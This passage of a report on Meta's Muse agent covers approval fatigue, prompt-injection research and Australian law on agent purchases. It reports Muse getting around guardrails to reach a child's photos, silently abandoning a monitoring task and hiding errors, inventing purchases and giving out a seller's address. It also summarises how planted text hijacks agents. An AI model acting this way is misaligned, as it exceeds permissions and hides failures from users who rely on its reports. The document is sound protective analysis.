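Reece tested part of this on his own computer. He added code to his Mac app to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried going through another app that had the necessary access, and macOS showed a warning that Aten would surely have noticed. Some other developers are blunter, and Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes one who believes Aten granted the access and won't admit it.

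The tests make it likely that Full Disk Access was on, whatever Aten remembers. They don't show how the connector was switched on, because that setting is in Meta's app and macOS does not enforce it. If Aten had granted disk access for some other reason, Meta's switch was the only remaining barrier, and a bug could have turned it on. He could also have switched it on himself and forgotten. Tsai points out that Mac users have no way to see what an app with Full Disk Access did, so Aten could not have proved his case even if he was right.

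Neither explanation is reassuring, because a professional technology writer could not work out afterwards what he had allowed. Apple seems to share this concern. On 2 October, without naming Muse, it said it would add controls so that people can grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action".

### Warnings from staff and from a security researcher

Some Meta employees had doubts before the launch, according to internal posts that Reuters reviewed for a story carried by the South African site TechCentral. One employee had asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails. This appears to be the case of the child's iCloud photos. Another had asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without mentioning them, and sometimes switched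 off the monitoring for no apparent reason.

The ticket failure shows a limit of approval requests unrelated to privacy. Muse can request approval before it acts, but the user sees no request when it fails to act, and may not find out until the concert has sold out.

Other staff were pleased. One wrote that Muse was so useful in planning a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had let it "hit the minimum bar we needed to". He also said nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. Shah was candid, but meeting a minimum is a modest standard for software that can read a person's email.

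Two days after Muse reached Australia, *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a further Reuters report on internal posts in which staff described Muse reading Signal chats, posting bank balances and inventing purchases. Meta called these isolated incidents.

Patrick Wardle, who had found the flaw in the Mac app that Meta fixed within a day, gave the bluntest advice, which was not to install Muse at all. iTnews put that advice in its headline. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described a separate weakness that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher reported it through the bug bounty, and Meta strengthened its safety warning.

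Wardle's advice made most sense when he gave it, before the fix. But such flaws matter to approvals because an intruder who can pose as the user may also be able to grant permissions.

### Approval fatigue

The reflexive approving that Meta's executives described to Axios is known as approval fatigue.

The best figures come from coding agents, which programmers have used for longer. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that its users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But because approving is almost always the right answer, people learn to stop checking.

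Suppose a Muse user gets ten approval requests a day and would, after thinking about it, refuse one in 500. Someone who read every request carefully would find a reason to refuse about once every 50 days, and few people would keep reading that carefully for long.

Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

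That trade-off may be sensible for a programmer with the agent's output on the screen. It suits Muse less well, because a personal agent appeals to people largely because it works while they are asleep or at the shops. Robb didn't know the conversation was happening, so he couldn't interrupt it.

His case also shows that people can give up control to avoid approval fatigue before they experience it. "Allow Always" exists to spare them a stream of requests, and anyone who expects fifty messages about a keyboard has a good reason to choose it. Users are more likely to pay attention to each request when there are fewer of them, but each one then covers more.

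### Prompt injection

Approval requests are also a defence against prompt injection. Some attacks will get past Muse's training and filters, and approval requests are supposed to catch them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against these and related attacks. In the originally published results, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 worked, or about one in 30.

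Newer models resist these attacks better. In November 2025 Anthropic put the success rate of attacks on its browser agent at about 1%, and said this was still a meaningful risk. All these figures are about a year old and none is for Muse, so they are only a guide to the general problem. But even a low success rate matters, because attackers can easily repeat an attack. Someone who sends the same planted text to 10,000 agents and succeeds with 1% of them has taken control of 100.

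Those 100 users might then get an approval request. The attacker can't reword the request, but a user could read an accurate description of an email to an unfamiliar address and still not know that a stranger's web page prompted it. A tired user who has approved twenty emails that week may well approve this one too.

A standing permission removes even that chance. Robb's Marketplace agent read messages from buyers, had access to his address and sent replies. Meta's own Agents Rule of Two calls for human supervision when an agent has all three abilities, but "Allow Always" removed it. Usman got the address by asking to buy a keyboard, and a burglar could have done the same without planting any instructions for the agent.

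This is the strongest argument against Meta's arrangement, because it relies on a principle Meta itself published. Meta could reply that Sentinel was still checking every message, and that Meta's rule accepts a reliable automatic check in place of a person. The check wasn't enough here, because Sentinel was checking for a permission that Robb had already given.

### Purchases and "lower-risk" tasks

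Meta says that Muse asks for approval before every purchase, which seems to conflict with its statement that lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them. For those tasks, according to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel asks only when no existing policy allows the action.

The statements are compatible if no standing permission can cover a purchase. A person could then let Muse reply to messages for a month but would still have to approve a $12 phone case. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that an independent inspection of the app's code found three separate checkout paths, so all three must require approval for the promise to hold. Reporters or researchers could easily check this by making a small purchase through each.

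This rule is the most valuable of Meta's safeguards for shoppers. The request comes when people are usually attentive, and the single-use card limits the charge to the amount they approved. The request can't show them whether a better offer existed, and the legal effect of their approval is a separate question.

It is hard to decide which actions count as lower-risk. Robb was selling, so the rule on purchases did not apply, yet the messages Muse sent committed him to a price and a meeting. Permission for a type of action, such as replying on Marketplace, covers both a trivial message like "still available" and a serious one that contains a home address. Meta could require a new approval request whenever a message would reveal an address, accept an offer or arrange to meet someone. That would have added one tap to Robb's sale of the keyboard.

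### What users can do, and what the government advises

Read-only email, which Fast Company Middle East also mentions, is a sensible first setting for users who want to narrow Muse's access. Muse can still find a booking reference or summarise a long thread, and the worst risk from that connector is that it learns too much. The user has to send the replies, which is a minor inconvenience for most people. Withdrawing access later helps less than it seems to. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent can take in a person's whole transaction history within seconds and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", where the risk depends on which keys the person is given.

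The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it published in 2026 with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It also recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, and says that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

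The guidance is written for organisations with security staff, so it applies only loosely to households. Muse follows part of it, since Sentinel controls when the user is asked for approval and the agent can't overrule Sentinel. But a new user who followed the guidance literally would start with a spare email address and a restaurant booking, while Meta's setup screens prompt people to connect their most important accounts.

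An Australian selling a couch on Marketplace would do better to choose "Allow One Time", give a nearby station as the pickup point, and switch off unwanted permissions in the settings instead of telling Muse to stop.

### A few stories among millions of users

Within weeks of the American launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse each week, and the press has reported perhaps a dozen incidents in detail. Meta calls these incidents isolated. That could be true, but the coverage doesn't show how common they are. The news might look much the same whether one user in a million had a serious mishap each week, which would be about three cases, or one in a thousand, which would be about 3,000. Reporters can't cover every case, most people don't have Robb's followers or Aten's column, and some users will never learn what their agent did. The coverage could also make mishaps seem more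 common than they are, because people with an audience have a reason to push a new product until it does something strange, and Robb said he went into it "like a guinea pig".

The number of stories is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but some of the stories are informative on their own. Muse gave out Robb's address again, five times, under the same permission, so other sellers who chose the same option would probably have had the same experience. That is a general fault in Meta's design of the permission, even if few people ran into it. The $100 mistake does not establish such a fault, because language models make occasional errors and only an error rate would show whether Muse makes too many. Aten's case is too uncertain to support a conclusion about anyone else.

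Meta has the records to work out those rates. It could publish how many actions Muse takes under standing permissions, how often users reverse one or complain about it, and how many approval requests people refuse. It could also publish how long people take to answer, since someone who approves an email in half a second has not read it. Meta could also show volunteers an occasional fake request that they ought to refuse, and count how many notice. Australia's planned AI regulator might not collect any of this, because the notification duty the government has described covers cybersecurity incidents, and Meta says nothing was breached in Toronto.

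Researchers could repeat Robb's test without waiting for Meta. Twenty volunteers could list cheap items on Marketplace and choose "Allow Always". Colleagues could then pose as buyers, both before and after the volunteers tell Muse to keep their addresses private. The test would take a weekend and would also show whether Meta has made the approval request any clearer.

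## Who bears the loss when Muse buys the wrong thing?

On the day Muse launched in Australia, a radio station on the New South Wales south coast ran the headline *Would you give an AI access to your wallet?* (Darko, 2026). Darko was fairly relaxed about the question, and noted that Google's rival agent, Gemini, shops under a spending cap that the user sets in advance. A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but it doesn't settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

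Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said his bank bars outside agents such as Muse from connecting to customers' accounts because the risk to customers and the bank is too high, according to *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用* (2026) from Taiwan's Yam News. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reported that Britain's financial regulator told technology companies to check whether their agents provide payment services or financial advice, and that calling themselves "technology providers" would not exempt them from the rules.

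Australian law already settles some of the easier cases. If a dishwasher is faulty, for example, it doesn't matter whether the customer or Muse ordered it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question in its title "wide open", which is fair for the hardest cases.

Meta's answer focuses mostly on preventing bad purchases. It says Muse asks before it buys anything and never sees the user's payment details. These safeguards should make bad purchases rarer, but Kantra (2026) warned in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* that people will click through the requests without reading them. When a purchase still goes wrong, who bears the loss depends more on the contracts behind the payment than on the safeguards.

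### How the money moves

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. The buyer saves a card with Link and connects Muse to the account. When Muse finds something to buy, the buyer receives a request to approve an amount. After approval, Link supplies a single-use virtual card capped at that amount, and the seller charges it. Link charges the buyer's saved card, where the transaction appears under a label that starts with "LNKAGNT", followed by the seller's name.

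The limit stops a seller, or a thief who steals the number, from taking more than the buyer agreed to, but it doesn't help if the approved amount was wrong. In a test by a columnist for the technology site CNET, Muse's final total for a belt was off by US$5 and Muse could not explain why, Yam News reported. The columnist finished the purchase by hand, but many people would have accepted the US$5 difference.

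The other main route is Shopify's Shop Pay, where the store normally charges the buyer's saved card, as it would for a purchase on its website. Dynamic Business lists both services for Australia, and Meta's promise to ask every time covers both.

The difference between the two could matter in a dispute. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), Link provides "a separate service" when it pays for an agent's purchase, and the buyer reimburses it. When Link creates a separate payment method, the buyer doesn't get the underlying card's offers, benefits or rewards. A buyer could therefore lose a credit card's free purchase insurance by letting Muse pay through Link. Darko reports that buyers still get their card's reward points when Gemini makes purchases through Google Pay.

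### What Stripe and Meta accept responsibility for

Stripe's terms for agents put nearly all the risk on the buyer. A person who connects an agent is responsible for its purchases "as if you had taken the action yourself". That includes purchases that the person never intended, that differ from the instructions, or that result from bugs or hallucinations (false statements that language models sometimes produce). Stripe makes an exception only for its own technical failures.

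The terms also define the buyer's approval rather narrowly, because a "Spend Request" is an amount of money. Muse may well show the product beside that amount, but for Link's purposes, someone who taps "approve" has agreed to spend A$849, not to buy a particular machine of a particular width.

Link is a little more generous, according to its help page. A buyer who can't resolve the problem with the seller can ask Link for a refund within 120 days if Link charged twice, the charge was fraudulent, it came after the buyer had disconnected the agent, or it went through without the buyer's biometric approval, such as a fingerprint. Link pays at most $500 per transaction and decides case by case. It won't consider claims that the agent chose the wrong product, and refers those buyers to the "agent platform", which for Muse is Meta.

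Disconnecting Muse stops new purchases, but it may not cancel a subscription the buyer has already approved.

American buyers have further protection. Meta says Muse is the first agent covered by Link's purchase protection, and Relevant Audience lists free cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, along with free returns and a return guarantee, on eligible purchases. The return benefits could help an American who bought the wrong size. Cover Genius, a Sydney company, handles the claims. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), in terms dated 8 September, limits the scheme to residents of the United States, and its special clause for Muse applies to purchases made there. Stripe may have changed those terms since then to cover Australians.

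How much responsibility Meta takes for Muse's purchases depends partly on the terms Australians accept when they sign up. Its terms for two other products differ on how much responsibility it accepts. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. But in an Australian addendum for small businesses that use its Horizon headset-management service, Meta (2023) accepted that the Australian Consumer Law might apply and that the service came with guarantees despite the general disclaimer.

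Moltbook is a poor precedent for Muse in one respect. Moltbook's users bring agents that Meta did not build, so Meta can reasonably say it has no control over them, but Meta built Muse, chose its model and wrote its instructions.

### Does an order placed by software bind the buyer?

When Muse buys the wrong thing, the user usually still has a contract with the shop. Australian courts decide whether a contract exists by asking what a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood. A shop that receives an order with a name, an address and a working card number has good reason to think the customer intends to buy.

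Under section 15C of the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated system is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step, even if both sides used software. The states and territories have matching provisions. However, section 15C does not determine who the parties to the contract are.

If a human assistant made the purchase, agency law would fill that gap. The purchase would bind the employer if the employer had given the assistant authority to make it, or had led the seller to believe the assistant had that authority. Meta calls Muse an agent, but it can't be one in this sense because it is not a legal person. A court would more likely treat it as a tool that the buyer used to place an order. The result is much the same if the buyer approved the purchase, but less clear if Muse did something the buyer never asked for.

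Under section 15D, someone who makes an input error while dealing with another party's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, can withdraw the mistaken part. They must tell the other party as soon as possible and must not have had any material benefit from the goods. The rule is meant for cases like a shopper typing 11 instead of 1 on a badly designed website.

The section fits Muse badly because it covers errors by a natural person, and Muse is not one. Most online checkouts also show a summary before payment, which counts as a chance to correct the order even if only software looked at it. Parliament added the section in 2011, when shoppers had little reason to worry about software misreading their instructions.

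A buyer might instead argue that the contract was made by mistake. Australian courts can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was seriously mistaken about its terms and kept quiet. When two programs make the deal, it is hard to say what either side knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmers had known when they wrote the software, and it let the trades stand. That approach worked because the software followed fixed rules. Nobody at Meta decides which dishwasher Muse buys, so a court would have no programmer's state of mind to examine.

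### What the buyer can claim from the seller, and from Meta

The Australian Consumer Law gives household buyers guarantees that no contract can remove. Goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer made known to the seller. For a major failure, the buyer can choose between a refund and a replacement. For a minor failure, the seller can choose to repair the goods instead. A buyer has no general right to return something that works and matches its description, so a person who chose badly depends on the shop's returns policy.

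Buyers keep these rights when they buy through Muse. Under Stripe's terms, the merchant sells the goods to the buyer, and paying with Link's virtual card doesn't make Stripe the seller.

Muse might strengthen the guarantee that a product is fit for a purpose the buyer has disclosed. Shoppers on a website seldom tell the shop what they need a product for, but Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to deal with stores' own agents. If Muse tells a store's agent that a dishwasher has to fit a 45 cm gap, the buyer has made a purpose known to the seller. If the agent replies that a model will fit and it doesn't, the store could owe a refund.

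A claim against Meta would rest on different guarantees. Companies that supply services to consumers must use due care and skill, and a service must be reasonably fit for a result that the consumer asked for. Meta probably couldn't avoid these guarantees just because Muse is free for most people, since the definition of a consumer depends on the kind of service and sets a maximum price but no minimum. Still, applying them to a free AI agent would be new.

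Meta would have better arguments on the facts. "Due care and skill" does not require perfection, and people accept that software makes errors. Meta could also say that a buyer who approved the purchase was not relying on Muse alone. The buyer would reply that checking sizes is the tedious work Muse is meant to take over.

Being based in the United States would probably not exempt Meta from Australian consumer law. Valve, the American company behind the Steam games store, told Australian customers that they had no right to refunds, and argued that the law of Washington State governed its contracts. In 2016 the Federal Court accepted that Washington law governed the contracts, but held that the Australian consumer guarantees applied anyway, and fined Valve A$3 million.

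In October 2024, Treasury began consulting on how well the Australian Consumer Law copes with AI. It concluded a year later that the law was broadly fit for the job, which suggests that shoppers have some protection. However, that conclusion concerned AI products in general, and it is unclear how the law applies when a free-to-use agent orders the wrong appliance.

### False statements and unfair terms

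A business must not mislead people in trade or commerce, even by accident. Someone who loses money because of a misleading statement can sue for the loss. A separate rule bans false statements about a buyer's rights and remedies, which would include telling someone that a shop offers free returns when it doesn't.

Working out whose statement it was is harder. In 2013 the High Court cleared Google over misleading advertisements in its search results, because the advertisers had written them and ordinary users would have understood that Google was only passing them on. Meta could make the same argument if Muse repeated an error from a shop's website. That argument is much weaker if the shop's page was correct and Muse misreported it, because only Meta's system produced the false statement.

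A small Canadian case supports the same conclusion. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal found remarkable. Unlike the airline's chatbot, though, Muse is supposed to act for the buyer rather than the seller.

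The rules on unfair contract terms could also help. A term in a standard consumer contract is void if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would harm the consumer, and isn't reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. ASIC, the financial regulator, enforces parallel rules that cover most payment services.

Stripe's clause on bugs and hallucinations could plausibly be challenged, since it makes buyers pay for faults they can neither see nor prevent. Stripe could reasonably argue that it doesn't control the agents people connect, and that someone has to carry the risk. Meta could hardly use that defence for a similar clause about Muse, because it is the company best able to find and fix Muse's faults, and it can spread the cost of mistakes over millions of users.

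Striking out the clause wouldn't by itself entitle the buyer to compensation. They would still need to show that Meta or Stripe had breached a guarantee, misled them or broken a promise.

### Banks, the ePayments Code and chargebacks

The ePayments Code sets out who bears the loss when someone takes money from an account without permission. It is voluntary, but most Australian banks have signed up. A customer usually pays nothing, or at most $150, unless they contributed to the loss, for example by sharing a passcode.

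Under the Code, who bears the loss depends on whether the payment was unauthorised. A payment made with the customer's knowledge and consent doesn't count as unauthorised, so a purchase the buyer approved isn't covered, even if it was a bad one. The Code's rules on mistaken payments don't help either, because they deal with money sent to the wrong account number and not with an order for the wrong dishwasher.

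An unapproved purchase falls somewhere between authorised and unauthorised. The buyer connected Muse and let Link charge the card, but did not agree to this payment. Under Stripe's terms, a purchase by a connected agent does not count as unauthorised for its American protection, but a private contract with Stripe shouldn't determine what "unauthorised" means between an Australian and their bank.

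Chargebacks are a separate remedy. Visa and Mastercard let a bank reverse a card payment for reasons such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that don't match their description. Customers have no direct right to a chargeback under the card companies' rules, so they have to ask their bank, which must act within a time limit. If the bank refuses without good reason, they can complain for free to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority.

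Link may complicate this. With Shop Pay, the charge on the buyer's card comes from the shop. With Link's virtual card, it comes from Link, which can argue that it did its job by sending the money on. A bank used to checking whether goods arrived might conclude that the dispute is between the buyer and a shop that never charged the card. Link's help page says that buyers can dispute a charge with their bank, but Stripe or the banks could easily clarify whether the bank would then reverse it for a faulty product.

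### An illustration: the A$849 dishwasher

This example is invented. Priya, the Melbourne user from the earlier examples, has a 45 cm gap in her kitchen. She asks Muse to find a dishwasher, and it buys one for A$849 from an Australian online store, paying through Link. The purchase goes wrong in four ways.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays | Main rule | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is faulty | The store | Guarantee of acceptable quality | Very |
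| It is 60 cm wide, and Priya approved it | Priya, at first | Contract law and the store's returns policy | Fairly, against the store; a claim on Meta is untested |
| Muse misstated the returns policy | Meta, or the store if the error was its own | Misleading conduct | Moderately |
| Priya never approved it | Not Priya, in the end | Lack of authority, and Meta's promise to ask | Moderately, though not about who refunds her |

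If the dishwasher leaks on its second day, it hardly matters to Priya's claim that Muse bought it. The store has to put things right, and if the machine's size makes it expensive to return, the store has to collect it at its own cost. If the leak ruins her floor, she can claim for that too. Her main risk is that the store is a shell company that never answers email. Muse's tendency to choose well-known merchants, whatever its effect on small shops, would help her here.

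The most awkward case is a dishwasher that is the wrong size. The store has done nothing wrong, because it described the machine correctly and delivered what Muse ordered. If the store accepts returns, Priya may lose only the cost of freight. If it doesn't, she is left with a working dishwasher she can't install, though she may have a claim against Meta for failing to use due care and skill.

That claim would depend on what she told Muse and what the approval request showed. Suppose she told Muse about the 45 cm gap, and the request showed a picture and a price but no width. She could argue that Muse had the measurement it needed and that the request left out the one she needed to check. If the request had said "60 cm wide" in plain type, her case would be much weaker. A court might also consider that Meta knows people approve requests by reflex, since its own executives have said so. The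 outcome is uncertain, and few people would go to court over A$849.

In the third version, Priya worries about the size and asks Muse whether she can return the machine. Muse tells her that returns are free for 30 days, but the store charges a 15% restocking fee of $127.35 and makes her pay $90 for freight, so returning it costs her $217.35. She could recover roughly that amount, because the law compensates people for what they lost by believing the false statement and doesn't automatically refund the whole price.

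The store would owe Priya the money if its connector had given Muse the wrong policy. Otherwise her claim would be against Meta, which might cite a warning that Muse can make mistakes. A general warning rarely excuses a specific false statement, but a court can reduce the damages if Priya failed to take reasonable care of her own interests, for instance by not opening the returns page that Muse had linked to. She would also need proof. Her best proof would be the conversation with Muse, a written record that most people who get bad advice in a shop don't have.

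The last version, in which Muse buys the machine without asking, is the most alarming, but it isn't the one that leaves Priya worst off. Meta has promised that Muse will ask before every purchase, so she can say that the promise was misleading and that the service failed to work as promised. She also has a good argument that she never agreed to buy anything, although the store will reply that the order looked normal and that it has already shipped the machine.

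Her quickest way to get money back is probably through Link, which, according to its help page, allows refunds for charges made without biometric approval. The $500 limit would leave her $349 short. The limit may be in US dollars, but even then she would fall short unless the Australian dollar were worth less than about 59 US cents. She can ask her bank for the whole amount, but the bank may tell her that she authorised Link. Link won't review a transaction that she has already disputed with her bank, so she should choose carefully.

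All this assumes she can show that she didn't approve the purchase, but Meta and Stripe hold the records. Someone who tapped "approve" while half asleep would also sincerely deny approving it, as would someone whose teenager picked up the phone. Standing permissions make it even harder to establish what a user approved, as the Marketplace seller in Toronto discovered.

### Is the existing law enough?

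The case for leaving the law alone is stronger than it first appears. Its main rules don't mention any technology, and they have worked for mail order, vending machines and websites. People have also always borne the risk of sending someone else to the shops. A special law for agents could become outdated quickly or discourage companies from offering them. It also seems unlikely to add much for faulty goods, which are presumably among the most common reasons people want their money back.

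Critics can point to the wrong-size dishwasher. The store did nothing wrong, Stripe refers the buyer to Meta, and Meta may have a contract that lets it refer the buyer back to the approval request. Each company's position is defensible, but the buyer bears the loss despite having the least control over the mistake. The sums are also too small to justify a lawsuit, so the uncertainty could last for years, which would favour the companies.

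The critics are right about that gap, though it is narrower than "wide open" suggests. It covers purchases where the agent made a mistake and the seller did nothing wrong. The law's guarantee of due care and skill could deal with these purchases, but nobody has yet tried to use it this way.

A test case could settle whether that guarantee applies to a free agent, and whether an approval request shifts the blame to the user. Priya won't bring one, but the competition regulator, the ACCC, could, as it did against Valve and Trivago. It would want a pattern of similar errors, so complaints about small purchases are worth making even if the money isn't worth recovering.

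Guidance from regulators would be faster. ASIC could say whether a payment that an agent makes without the required approval counts as unauthorised under the ePayments Code. The ACCC could say what an approval request has to show before a company can rely on it, such as the size, the seller, the total cost and the returns policy. The guidance wouldn't bind a court, but banks and technology companies tend to follow such guidance to avoid becoming the test case.

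Industry standards might help with proof. Yam News reported that Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are developing an open standard for identifying a personal agent and confirming that its user has authorised it. Google's payment protocol for agents also ties purchases to limits set beforehand. A reliable record of what the buyer approved would resolve many disputes of the fourth kind, but it wouldn't help with the second kind, where everyone agrees that Priya tapped the button.

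Parliament could deal with that one by extending section 15D to mistakes made by a person's software. Priya could then cancel the order if she acted promptly and hadn't used the machine. But the store would pay for an error it didn't make, and small retailers who never chose to deal with AI agents would have reason to complain. A fairer version would let the buyer cancel and make the company that runs the agent cover the freight and any loss in the machine's value. Meta already arranges something similar for Americans through Link's return guarantee, so it can hardly argue that the idea is unworkable.
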